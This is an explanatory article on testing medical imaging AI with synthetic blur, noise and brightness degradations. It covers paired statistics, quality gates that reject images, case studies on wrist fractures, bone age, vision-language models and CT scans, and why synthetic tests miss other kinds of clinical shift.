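The result depends heavily on *p*. For example, the software might miss a patient's disease only when blur exceeds 0.4 mm. If the tester draws severities evenly from 0 to 0.5 mm, the software fails on 20% of draws. If the tester instead draws from the distribution at real clinics, and only 2% of images there are that blurred, the software fails on 2%. A probabilistic robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution used to calculate it.

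The clinic measurements can supply that distribution. The tester can pick a clinic image at random, take its measured blur, noise and brightness, and apply all three to a test image. This preserves the combinations that occur in practice.

Random draws can still miss rare failures. If 100 draws for one patient produce no error, the true failure rate for that patient could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

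Worst-case search looks for those failures deliberately. For each patient, a program searches the range for a severity that produces a wrong answer, and counts the patient as detected only if it finds none. This is useful during development, when the aim is to find weaknesses. It is too pessimistic as an estimate of clinical performance, because it tests every patient at the image quality where the software performs worst.

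A related measure, the failure point, shows how much margin the device has. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of generated everyday images, defines it as the lowest severity at which a classifier gets an image wrong. If many failure points lie just beyond the range limit, a slightly worse scanner would cause many more errors, even if the device passes.

Testing at the limits of the ranges is demanding and gives a clear pass mark, while random sampling from clinic measurements estimates average performance. Worst-case search should come before the model is final.

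### A worked example with 500 patients

Suppose a developer tests 500 patients who have the disease, first on clean images and then with blur at the range limit. (The figures are invented.)

| | Detected at blur limit | Missed at blur limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected on clean image** | 440 | 20 | 460 |
| **Missed on clean image** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | 448 | 52 | 500 |

Sensitivity falls from 92.0% to 89.6%. The software loses 20 detections and gains 8, because blur pushes some scores up across the threshold as well as down. The fall is:

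$$d = \frac{20 - 8}{500} = 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. Another sample of 500 patients would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures that uncertainty, and for paired results it depends only on the patients whose answer changed and the sample size:

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{20 + 8 - (20-8)^2/500}}{500} = 0.0105$$

The 95% confidence interval is 2.4 ± 1.96 × 1.05, which runs from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The device passes if the whole interval lies below the pass mark, so it passes if the mark is 5 points and fails if it is 4.

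It fails the 4-point mark even though the measured fall was 2.4 points, because the data do not rule out a true fall of more than 4. In its draft, the FDA likewise recommends comparing a confidence limit with a goal set beforehand, and generally does not accept a primary analysis that ignores sampling uncertainty. The mark has to be set first because a developer who had already seen the 4.5 would have an obvious reason to decide that 5 points was clinically acceptable.

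The analysis has to pair each patient's clean result with their blurred result, which removes the variation between easy and difficult cases. If the developer treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 500, the upper limit would rise to 6.0 points and the device would fail both marks.

Worst-case search would also change the verdict. Even if the search covered only the clean image and the blur limit, only the 440 patients detected on both would count as detected, for a sensitivity of 88.0%. The 8 patients detected only with blur would no longer offset any of the 20 detected only without it. Sensitivity would drop by 4.0 points, with an upper limit of about 6, so the device would fail.

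#### Choosing the pass mark

The pass mark is a clinical judgment. A 5-point fall in sensitivity means 50 more missed cases for every 1,000 diseased patients whose images are at the blur limit. Few images are that poor, so the rate across a whole clinic would be much lower. A missed cancer does more harm than a missed minor fracture, so the pass mark should be stricter for cancer.

A pass mark of zero for the fall in accuracy is impractical. Hu and colleagues used this mark, requiring the upper confidence limit of the fall to be zero or less. A classifier whose accuracy truly did not change would pass under that rule only about 5% of the time. ResNet50 failed under Gaussian noise, with an estimated fall of 0.45 percentage points and an upper limit of about 1.5 points.

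The plan also needs a minimum sensitivity at the range limit, because software that performs poorly on clean images can still meet a limit on the fall. For example, its sensitivity might drop only from 60% on clean images to 59% on blurred ones. The plan needs equivalent pass marks for specificity, tested on patients without the disease, because software that flagged every blurred image would show no loss of sensitivity.

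#### Choosing the number of patients

The developer can calculate the sample size from a pilot study or an earlier version of the device. Let *q* be the expected share of patients whose answer changes in either direction, *d* the expected fall and *M* the pass mark. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of diseased patients is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - d^2)}{(M - d)^2}$$

With the rates in the example (*q* = 0.056 and *d* = 0.024), a 5-point mark requires about 640 diseased patients and a 4-point mark about 1,700. With the developer's 500 patients, a device with these rates would fail the 5-point mark about 30% of the time, even though it truly meets it.

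Finding 640 patients with the disease may be the most expensive part of the test. In a screening programme where 5% of people have the disease, the developer would need to collect images from about 13,000 people, unless it can select known cases from an archive.

### Why 20 copies of an image are not 20 patients

Altered images are easy to make, which tempts developers to use copies in place of patients. Suppose the tester applies 20 random blurs to each of the 500 images and finds the same average fall of 2.4 points. Treating the 10,000 results as 10,000 patients gives an interval of 1.9 to 2.9 points. The device now appears to pass even a 3-point mark, although the study has no new patients.

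The error lies in treating the copies as independent. A patient with a large, obvious tumour will probably test positive in all 20 copies, and a patient with a faint one may fail in most of them. If *m* is the number of copies per patient and ρ is the correlation between the results of two copies of the same image, the effective number of patients is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

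With a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 images provide as much information as about 617 patients. The upper limit of the interval is 4.3 points, so the device again fails the 4-point mark. More copies of each image could not raise this effective number above 500/0.8, or 625. If every copy of an image gave the same result, the correlation would be 1 and the 10,000 images would provide only as much information as 500 patients.

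A practical remedy is to resample patients instead of images. A program draws 500 patients at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 copies for each patient drawn. It recalculates the fall, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method is called the bootstrap. When test data include several observations per patient, the FDA recommends using it or another method that allows for correlation. Images of a person's two eyes, or several X-ray views of one person, are also correlated.

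Multiple degraded copies of each image average out the effect of any particular noise pattern and let the tester cover more severities. They make the estimate for these 500 patients more precise but add little information about other patients.

### When the device has to pass every condition

A realistic plan has perhaps ten conditions, such as the limits for blur, noise and brightness. Testing many conditions usually raises the risk of a false positive, but here that depends on the rule for passing.

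If the device has to pass all ten conditions, the developer needs no statistical correction, because testing more conditions does not raise the risk of the device passing by luck. If its true fall in performance exceeds the pass mark under one condition, a 95% interval gives it at most a 2.5% chance of passing that condition, so its chance of passing all ten cannot be higher.

If a device had to pass only one of ten independent tests, each with up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it, a device that should fail all ten could have a 22% chance of success (1 − 0.975¹⁰). A developer who tests ten conditions and reports only the favourable ones gets the same advantage, so the plan has to name the conditions and the report has to include them all.

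The stricter rule makes good devices more likely to fail. A device with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent conditions has only a 35% chance of passing them all. In practice the conditions share the same patients, so the results tend to agree and the true chance is between 35% and 90%. Guaranteeing an 80% chance of passing all ten under independence requires a power of about 98% for each condition, which in the worked example would double the number of diseased patients from about 640 to about 1,300.

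Requiring a pass on every listed condition gives developers a reason to list as few as possible. A reasonable compromise is to require a pass only at the limits of the most dangerous hazards and to report results at the other severities without a pass mark. Reviewers can then use the hazard list to check whether the developer left out a difficult condition.

### Arbitrary severities and misleading similarity scores

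Critics object that severity levels are arbitrary, which is true of most benchmarks. The levels in *AegisBench* range from mild to severe damage and, according to its documentation, are not matched to real events. In a check on 20 fixed images, a measured property such as sharpness changed steadily in the expected direction from one level to the next. This confirms that level 3 is worse than level 2 on average, but it cannot show that a camera would ever produce either.

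The choice of severity level can also change which model looks better. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with the type and severity of the alteration. In *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the gaps between medical segmentation models widened as severity rose. For models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss of overlap with the correct outline grew from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high. Models with all their weights retrained declined least steeply.

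When a manufacturer seeking approval compares a new device with a predicate, the severity of the image degradation can affect which device ranks higher. A manufacturer free to choose the severity could choose one that favours the new device. Setting the range from clinic measurements removes much of that freedom, and publishing results at every severity shows whether the ranking changes.

Some researchers try to avoid arbitrary severity levels by using similarity scores. Cui and colleagues used SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They adjusted each operator until the SSIM of the altered images fell within a target band, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Some operators could not reach the lowest band.

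Image degradations matched on similarity scores can still differ in difficulty. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes setting severity levels with SSIM and a second similarity score, using 500 images per dataset, before testing any model. At level 5, the custom sensor faults were still often harsher than the standard corruptions.

The medical problem is more serious, because similarity scores don't reflect which details matter. Microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can indicate breast cancer, occupy few pixels, so a blur that hides them may barely change the score. A brightness shift can change every pixel without hiding any detail.

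Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a study in which better-looking CT images were worse for finding cancer. The researchers work at the FDA but were not stating its policy. The study compared standard scans with low-dose scans reconstructed by AI. Radiologists rated the AI images slightly higher, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the signal-to-noise ratio in the liver lesions was also better. But they found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on the AI images, against 159 on the standard ones. The study changed both the dose and the reconstruction, so it cannot show which caused the drop in detection.

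Similarity scores can reasonably confirm that a degradation operator's levels run from mild to severe, but setting the limits of a range and showing that two operators are equally demanding require clinic measurements and a diagnostic test.

### When degradation erases the finding

A strong enough blur completely removes a small lesion from an image. The patient still has cancer, but the image no longer shows it, so "no cancer" is a correct reading of the image. If the reference standard came from radiologists reading the clean image, their label no longer fits the blurred one. The measured drop in performance then reflects both the classifier's weakness and the loss of information that no reader could recover.

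Radiologists can read the same degraded images as the classifier to provide a comparison. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) gave the same 720 breast X-ray examinations to ten radiologists and to neural networks. They used nine levels of Gaussian blur, from none to severe, and defined each level in millimetres on the breast.

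Each radiologist read each examination only once, at a random blur level, because a reader who had seen the sharp version might remember the lesion and find it again in the blurred one. This gave about 800 readings at each level, and a statistical model separated the effect of blur from the difficulty of each case and the habits of each reader. Earlier readings do not affect the networks' scores, so the networks scored every examination at all nine levels.

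Blur made malignant microcalcifications harder for both radiologists and networks to identify, which suggests that it removed useful information. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur impaired the networks but had almost no effect on the radiologists. Those images still contained the evidence needed to identify the lesions, but the networks had relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. Training the networks on blurred images largely restored their performance on soft tissue lesions, which supports this explanation.

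When Makino and colleagues combined the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust. A device could likewise meet a single pass mark for "cancer" despite a serious weakness on one type of lesion, so the plan should set separate marks for findings that depend on different kinds of detail. Separate marks require more patients. Their study had only 30 malignant soft tissue cases, and a device that lost none of 30 detections could still have a true loss rate of nearly 10%.

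Images that radiologists cannot read should stay in the test if clinics produce them, because the device will receive them too, and a missed cancer harms the patient even if a radiologist would also have missed it. The device should reject such an image and request another, so above the severity at which readers fail, the test should measure whether it does this instead of whether it finds the disease.

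Automated checks are cheaper than readers but can bias the result. Dünkel and colleagues compared two filters for removing generated images that no longer showed the intended object. Both removed about nine in ten of the invalid images, but one also discarded 36% of the valid images, compared with 12% for the other. Many of the valid images it discarded were difficult ones, and removing them reduced a classifier's measured loss of accuracy.

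### Images that the software rejects

Many medical products include a quality gate, which rejects poor images before they reach the classifier. A gate can protect patients, but it can also inflate the results, as an overly strict filter does. The FDA's draft illustrates this with two imaginary phone apps for skin disease that share one diagnostic model. The app with the stricter gate appears more accurate because it has rejected the difficult cases.

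The effect can be large enough to reverse a test result. In the earlier example, the classifier detects 448 of the 500 diseased patients at the blur limit. A gate might reject 50 of the blurred images, 30 that the classifier would have missed and 20 that it would have detected. The table shows the sensitivity for each way of counting those 50.

| How the analysis treats rejected images | Detected | Sensitivity |
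|---|---|---|
| No gate | 448 of 500 | 89.6% |
| Leaves them out | 428 of 450 | 95.1% |
| Counts them all as failures | 428 of 500 | 85.6% |

Leaving out the rejected images makes the device look better on blurred images than on clean ones, where it detected 92.0%. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis assuming the model would have misclassified them all. Under that assumption, if the gate accepted all the clean images, detection falls by 6.4 points on blurred images and the device fails the 5-point pass mark.

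Rejection rates in real clinics can be much higher than the 10% in this example. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven Thai clinics and found that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had designed the system to reject images below a certain quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Testing the system only on clear photographs would not have revealed this rejection rate.

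High rejection rates continued after that early deployment. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports results for 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Google's system classed 947 of them (20.9%) as ungradable for diabetic retinopathy, while human graders classed 596 (13.1%) that way. The system therefore rejected at least 351 patients whose photographs the graders could read. If software rejects 20.9% of diseased patients and every rejection counts as a failure, its sensitivity cannot exceed 79.1%.

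Patients whose images are rejected also differ from the others. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders could not read the images of 50 out of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. A cataract clouds the eye's lens, so a better camera or a second attempt may not help. Poor images in a clinic may be concentrated among patients with other eye disease. Synthetic blur misses this connection because the tester applies it to every patient's images.

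The software in that study had the opposite fault from Google's. It rejected only 4 of the 686 eyes and gave results for nearly all those that the graders considered unreadable. A low rejection rate therefore does not prove that a gate works well. The plan needs to define an unreadable image independently of the device. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) did this by having two specialists score each image and counting it as ungradable if they disagreed about its readability.

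Developers can fairly argue that counting every rejection as a failure is too harsh, since a rejected image need not lead to a missed diagnosis. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, patients were referred for an ungradable image, signs of disease or poor eyesight, and 2,412 of 7,651 (31.5%) were referred for one of these reasons. Referral protects patients only if they attend, which in the earlier deployment meant travelling to a specialist at another clinic. The test plan should state what happens after a rejection, and the report should give the worst-case figure alongside any analysis that assumes successful follow-up.

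## The case for accepting degradation tests as approval evidence

Supporters of degradation tests believe a diagnostic classifier has to tolerate imperfect images. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of robustness "a fundamental prerequisite" for widespread medical use. A regulator who agrees needs to measure it before the device goes on sale, and supporters think a degradation test does this more cleanly than most alternatives.

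### One patient, one change

When a classifier scores lower at a new hospital, differences in scanners, patients and diagnostic labels may all have contributed. A degradation test compares the classifier's output on the original and altered versions of the same image, so only the alteration can have caused a change.

The advantage is easy to see with labels. Suppose a classifier is right about a share *a* of patients, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong, for reasons unrelated to the classifier's own errors. With two categories, its measured accuracy is:

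$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of patients at each of two hospitals, but 2% of the labels are wrong at one and 10% at the other. It scores 88.4% at the first and 82.0% at the second, and the 6.4-point drop comes entirely from the labels. A degradation test uses the same labels before and after the images are degraded, so the measured fall in accuracy is (1 − 2*e*) times the true fall, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. Wrong labels therefore cannot create a fall, but they do shrink a real one. With 10% of labels wrong, a true fall of 5 points would appear as 4.

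The tests also take little computing time. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, turned 640 wrist X-rays into 43 altered test sets containing about 56,000 images. At the speed they report, 6 to 8 milliseconds per image, one graphics card could analyse them all in under eight minutes. Fixed random seeds make the tests repeatable. In *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, the seeds also ensured that every model received the same altered images, so differences in the noise could not favour one model over another.

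Synthetic tests can cover conditions that are too harmful or too rare to collect from real patients. To compare a classifier's answers at five radiation doses on real images of the same patient, a hospital would have to take five X-rays, and the extra exposures would not benefit the patient. Simulated noise avoids these exposures. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy*, a review of software that tracks tumours on live X-ray video during radiation treatment, proposes tests with reduced exposure and more photon and electronic noise. A developer might also wait years to find enough patients with a rare combination, such as a small lung nodule beside a large metal implant.

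Supporters can also point to how engineers test imaging hardware. They image a phantom, a test object of known composition, while varying one setting at a time, and measure sharpness and noise without involving a patient. A degradation test applies the same logic to software, using images of real anatomy in place of the phantom. The comparison is limited because engineers can use physics to predict a scanner's sharpness between two measured settings, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a neural network responds to blur.

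### Failures that degradation tests exposed

#### Wrist fractures

Lin and colleagues tested a network for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, in X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group. They applied most of the alterations after cropping each image to the bone and resizing it to 240 by 240 pixels. Blur ranged from σ = 0.5 to 3.0 pixels. The table shows some of the results. The counts were calculated from the published precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (sensitivity).

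| Alteration | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 25 | 92.0% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.5 | 22 | 101 | 80.8% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3.0 | 47 | 132 | 72.0% |
| Greyscale noise, strongest | 35 | 110 | 77.3% |
| JPEG compression, strongest | 26 | 124 | 76.6% |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 25 | 155 | 71.9% |
| Contrast enhancement (CLAHE), strongest | 136 | 11 | 77.0% |

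Blur reduced accuracy more than other alterations that changed the pixels by a similar amount. Lin and colleagues measured that amount with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are more alike. At a PSNR of about 37, accuracy was 76.3% with blur and 86.1% with JPEG compression. This ranking depends on using PSNR to match severity, and shrinking the whole X-ray gave slightly lower accuracy than any level of blur.

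Blur at σ = 3.0 made the network miss 21 more fractures and wrongly flag 107 more healthy wrists. The study suggests that blur hurts performance because it removes the edges and textures that reveal a fracture. That would explain the missed fractures but not the false alarms. The network may have treated blur itself as a sign of injury. No radiologists read the altered images, so the study cannot show how many of these errors a careful reader would also have made.

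CLAHE, a common method of increasing local contrast, makes X-rays easier for people to read, yet at the strongest setting the network missed almost half of the fractures. A hospital could turn on such a feature in its viewing software without suspecting that it affected the classifier. The defect is fixable, but accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal it.

One part of the study compared simulated degradation with real degradation. Doctors sometimes share X-rays as screenshots, so the researchers took screenshots of all 640 images in ordinary viewing software. Accuracy was 78.1% on screenshots 600 pixels wide from one program and 81.7% on images only shrunk to that width. On larger screenshots from another program, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.7% at the closest simulated size. Shrinking the images therefore predicted most of the accuracy lost to a real form of degradation, on the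 same patients. However, a screenshot is much easier to imitate than a different scanner, and all the X-rays came from a single institution.

#### Bone age

A slightly older case shows that a degradation test can find a defect that external validation misses. Doctors estimate a child's skeletal maturity, or bone age, from an X-ray of the hand. In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) summarise their University of Maryland tests of the network that won a 2017 competition to estimate bone age. They used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from another collection, which had not been used to train the network.

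The network's average error did not differ significantly between the two collections, so it passed the external test. Then the researchers rotated, flipped, brightened and inverted the images, changed their contrast and resolution, and added the letter markers that distinguish left hands from right. According to *Stress testing deep learning models*, a summary of the full paper, 15 of the 21 transformations significantly changed the error. In *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), AuntMinnie's report on the team's conference presentation, the largest average error was for images turned upside down, which raised it from 6.9 to 45.2 months.

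Rotating an image by 180 degrees moves the pixels without destroying any information. A radiologist would turn it back, so the fault lay with the network. The external test probably missed this fault because both collections had been carefully curated. Adding a second hospital's data does not test a classifier on upside-down images if both archives contain only upright ones.

At the presentation, a representative of 16Bit, which developed the network, asked how often such transformations occur in practice and whether they matter clinically. Samantha Santomartino conceded that some were extreme but said that rotated or overexposed images were not unusual and that milder changes had also caused errors. The question was fair, because a product that checks the orientation of every image before analysis would avoid the errors from rotation. The result is therefore a reason to add such a check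 or retrain the network. The tested version is no longer publicly available.

#### Models that answer in words

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, studied models that take an image and a written question and reply in text. They chose 200 images each of brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray, half of them from patients with disease. They degraded each image with noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping at two strengths, a weak one meant to leave the image readable and a strong one meant to make diagnosis impossible.

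Weak noise cut the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, from 76.0% to 46.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing would have scored about 50%. When the damage was strong, the models should have reported that the image was unusable, but on average they did so for only 19% of MRI scans, 13% of OCT images and 12% of X-rays. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely but only 5% when it had to choose from fixed categories, so a developer has to test the product with the instructions and answer format that customers will use.

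These models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The study is still a useful example of how to test separately whether a model can diagnose from a poor image and whether it can recognise an image that is too degraded to use. It also shows why improvements need careful interpretation. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on brain tumours by 8.9% relative to the original images. Cheng and colleagues had counted every refusal as an error, and they suspect that accuracy rose because the model refused fewer questions about the altered images. The paired design shows that the alteration changed the score, but it can't confirm that explanation.

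### Testing a closed CT product on a hospital's own scans

Developers ran or helped with many of the tests described so far, but a hospital buying a commercial product usually has no access to the network or its training data. In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this situation. The hospital needs only some of its own CT scans, an expert's annotations of them, and the ability to run the product.

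The method works backwards from the finished scan to an approximation of the raw measurements:

1. Software converts the scan's grey values into X-ray attenuation and removes the existing noise, keeping a copy of that noise for comparison.
2. It simulates X-ray beams passing through the cleaned scan from many angles.
3. It adds photon and electronic noise to the simulated measurements and reconstructs the scan.
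4. It adjusts the simulation until the artificial noise has the same texture as the noise it removed.
5. It lowers the simulated dose to make noisier versions, and the hospital runs each version through the product.

For a beam that meets total attenuation *S*, the photon count follows a Poisson distribution with mean *Q*₀*e*^(−*S*), where *Q*₀ is the number of photons that would arrive with nothing in the way. Lowering *Q*₀ makes the whole scan noisier, especially where the body is thick. Simulating noise in the photon counts avoids the main fault of adding it to each finished pixel, which is that the noise has the wrong texture. The same simulation can place a steel cylinder in the spine to produce metal streaks, or tilt the patient partway through the scan.

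Highton and colleagues average the fall in performance over severities, giving more weight to noise levels that are common in the available scans. In their lung dataset, the typical noise was 4 HU. The weights were 0.221 at 10 HU, 0.044 at 20 HU and 0.006 at 50 HU, with none at 100 HU or above, so 10 HU carries about 82% of the total weight. This weighting suits a hospital assessing its present scanners, but it works against the method's aim of also anticipating a scanner's deterioration or a future switch to lower doses. For that purpose, the hospital should look at each noise level separately.

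The researchers tested the method on networks they had trained themselves, not on a commercial product or a classifier. They used 30 test scans for each of two tasks, outlining the liver and finding lung nodules. Even so, the liver results show how a hidden design choice can matter. One network scored 0.808 on the Dice measure of overlap on clean scans. When the researchers retrained it on scans restricted to a narrow range of grey values around the liver, its clean score rose to 0.908, but its weighted loss under noise grew from 0.123 to 0.217. A buyer comparing clean results would choose the retrained version and couldn't see the setting that made it fragile.

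The researchers report a flaw in their motion test. They positioned the simulated movement relative to each nodule and, in one version of the test, moved it progressively closer. When the resulting break in the image fell right beside the nodule, it sometimes helped the network find the nodule's edge, so they recommend choosing the position at random. Most of the team worked for Aival, a company that tests medical AI, and so had a commercial interest in the method. A regulator's laboratory could use the same approach to check a manufacturer's results without seeing its code.

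### Why a failure proves more than a pass

All these studies are most convincing when a classifier fails, because a single good example can show that the device gives wrong answers under at least one condition it could encounter. Proving robustness from a pass is harder because the claim covers every condition the device could encounter, including those that nobody tested.

A drop in performance on degraded images is evidence of a defect in the classifier if the images still contain the evidence for the diagnosis, similar images could reach the classifier in practice, and the drop is too large to blame on chance. The degradation need not reproduce any particular scanner exactly, and the patients need not represent the whole population. But the test images must still be realistic enough to meet the second condition, because a network that fails on unrealistic static might handle real CT noise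 well.

A general claim of robustness also requires that the synthetic degradations resemble real defects, that the list of hazards has no serious gaps, that combinations of defects do no unexpected harm, and that the test patients resemble future ones. The classifier must also behave predictably between the tested severities, and the evidence on this is mixed. Islam and colleagues found that performance changed steadily in one direction as their alterations grew stronger. In the wrist study, accuracy fell at every step of blur, but missed fractures went from 26 to 29, 27, 22, 27, 41 and 47.

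Results for individual patients can be less predictable than averages. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took images that a medical vision-language model had classified correctly and confidently, and tested the model on each at 14 further levels of noise or blur, ending with a completely black picture. Some answers became wrong and stayed wrong, while others recovered or switched back and forth, so a model that is correct at two severities may still be wrong at one between them.

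Their experiment also shows how a model can pass for the wrong reason. On one set of radiology questions, the wording alone gave some indication of which images the model would answer correctly. A model that guesses well from the question will look robust to blur because it barely uses the image. A classifier that takes only images can also look robust by favouring one answer. With the X-rays shrunk to 400 pixels, the wrist network would have passed a test of sensitivity alone, since it missed one fracture fewer than on the originals, but it flagged 45% of healthy wrists as fractured.

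An example with invented figures shows the difference between the two results. Suppose that 30% of devices submitted for approval are fragile, meaning that they would perform unacceptably in ordinary clinics because of image quality, and that a degradation test wrongly fails 5% of the sound devices. The table shows how likely a device is to be fragile given its test result, depending on what share of the fragile devices the test catches.

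| Share of fragile devices the test catches | Chance of fragility after a fail | Chance of fragility after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 30% | 72% | 24% |

Failing even the weaker test is alarming, because few sound devices fail it. Passing it lowers the chance that a device is fragile only from 30% to 24%. The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on the share of real weaknesses that the test can detect, which testers cannot learn from the altered images without a comparison with real scanner changes.

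A pass is even weaker evidence when developers trained the network on the test's own alterations. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a new bone-age network trained and tested on the same set of transformations. Its average error on altered images was 5.6 months, compared with a published 6.8 months for the earlier competition winner. The result does show that developers can repair the defect the Maryland team found.

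### What a pass supports

Supporters can answer these objections well by making a narrower claim. A developer could state that, for patients like those in the test, added blur of up to 0.46 mm lowers sensitivity by less than 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The paired test supports that statement directly. The statement does not require a complete list of hazards because it covers only blur, but it does require a large enough sample and blur applied at the right point in the imaging chain.

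Some published studies keep to this kind of claim more carefully than others. *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease* describes a network that screens photographs of the face and tongue for heart disease. Changing brightness or contrast by up to 20% and adding slight noise left its AUC between 0.893 and 0.900, compared with 0.896 on the unaltered images. The paper cites this as a sign that the network will generalise across many clinics, but three mild alterations cannot support so broad a conclusion. The blood-smear study is more careful and describes its alterations as "stress tests, not validated simulations" of particular microscopes.

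A claim that a classifier is robust within a tested range is useful only if clinics can relate that range to their own images. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) attempts to make this possible for MRI by linking eight alterations to clinical causes and scaling them so that level 3 represents moderate degradation and level 5 a severity that clinics rarely see. A pass at level 3 is then easier to interpret than a pass at an arbitrary setting. However, the links vary in quality. The study represents the sensitivity of the scanner's receiving coils with a uniform change in brightness, but coil sensitivity actually produces a bias field, in which brightness varies across the image. Passing that test therefore supports a claim about robustness to overall brightness changes but provides very little evidence about robustness to coil effects.

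When the tested limits are given in physical units, a hospital can check whether its own images fall within them. A pass offers no assurance for images blurrier than the tested limit. If the hospital's images are within the tested ranges for blur, noise and brightness and the device still performs badly, the hospital has reason to look for another cause, such as a different mix of patients or a kind of image processing not included in the test.

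Passing such a degradation test could reasonably replace some evidence that would otherwise require extra radiation or years of collecting rare cases. It could also show that an updated classifier tolerates blur as well as the old version, provided both are tested on the same altered images. It cannot replace repeated scans of the same patient, which some US device rules require as a precision study, because repeated scans also capture changes in positioning and technique that no blur or noise operator reproduces.

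## The case for relying on real images from several clinics

Critics of degradation tests argue that positioning and technique are only two of the many things that vary between hospitals. These differences tend to occur together, and nobody can list them all in advance. A tester can simulate a difference only after learning that it exists, whereas real images from a new clinic include differences that nobody has noticed.

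These differences can be closely linked even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable chest X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were stored in the hospital's archive with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Manufacturer, image processing and pneumonia rates therefore varied together, and the researchers noticed the reversed images only when they later looked at the X-rays by hand.

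Some differences are not in the images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 trial of AI at the screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. An old coding error ended mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI. Altering stored images could not have revealed that fault.

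### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the differences between clinics into five kinds. They use three variables: *Z* is the patient's actual anatomy, *X* is the image of it, and *Y* is the recorded diagnosis. If the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy produces the image, so the joint probability is:

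$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$$

If a radiologist assigned the diagnosis by reading the image, the anatomy comes first and the diagnosis last:

$$P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(*X*∣*Z*) describes the images that a clinic's equipment produces from a given anatomy. The two formulas contain five different terms, and each kind of shift occurs when one of those terms differs between clinics.

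| Shift | What differs between clinics | Can blur, noise or brightness reproduce it? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, *P*(*X*∣*Z*) | Scanner, settings, image processing | Partly | A software upgrade roughly tripled an AI's recall rate |
| Population, *P*(*Z*) | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits | No | An AI recalled fewer women than human readers on first visits but more on later ones |
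| Prevalence, *P*(*Y*) | Share of patients with the disease | No | The same model's positive results were right 1.5% of the time at one hospital and 40.1% at another |
| Annotation, *P*(*Y*∣*X*) | Rules and people that assign the labels | No | One hospital's labels counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia |
| Disease appearance, *P*(*Z*∣*Y*) | Stage, form or treatment of the disease | No | COVID-19 images came from journal figures in one dataset and from patients with positive laboratory tests in another |

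Blur, noise and brightness operators alter a finished image without changing the patient or the diagnosis, so they can affect only *P*(*X*∣*Z*). Even a perfect set of operators would leave the other four kinds of shift untested. Castro and colleagues similarly point out that noise and intensity changes during training give a model no new information about how common a disease is.

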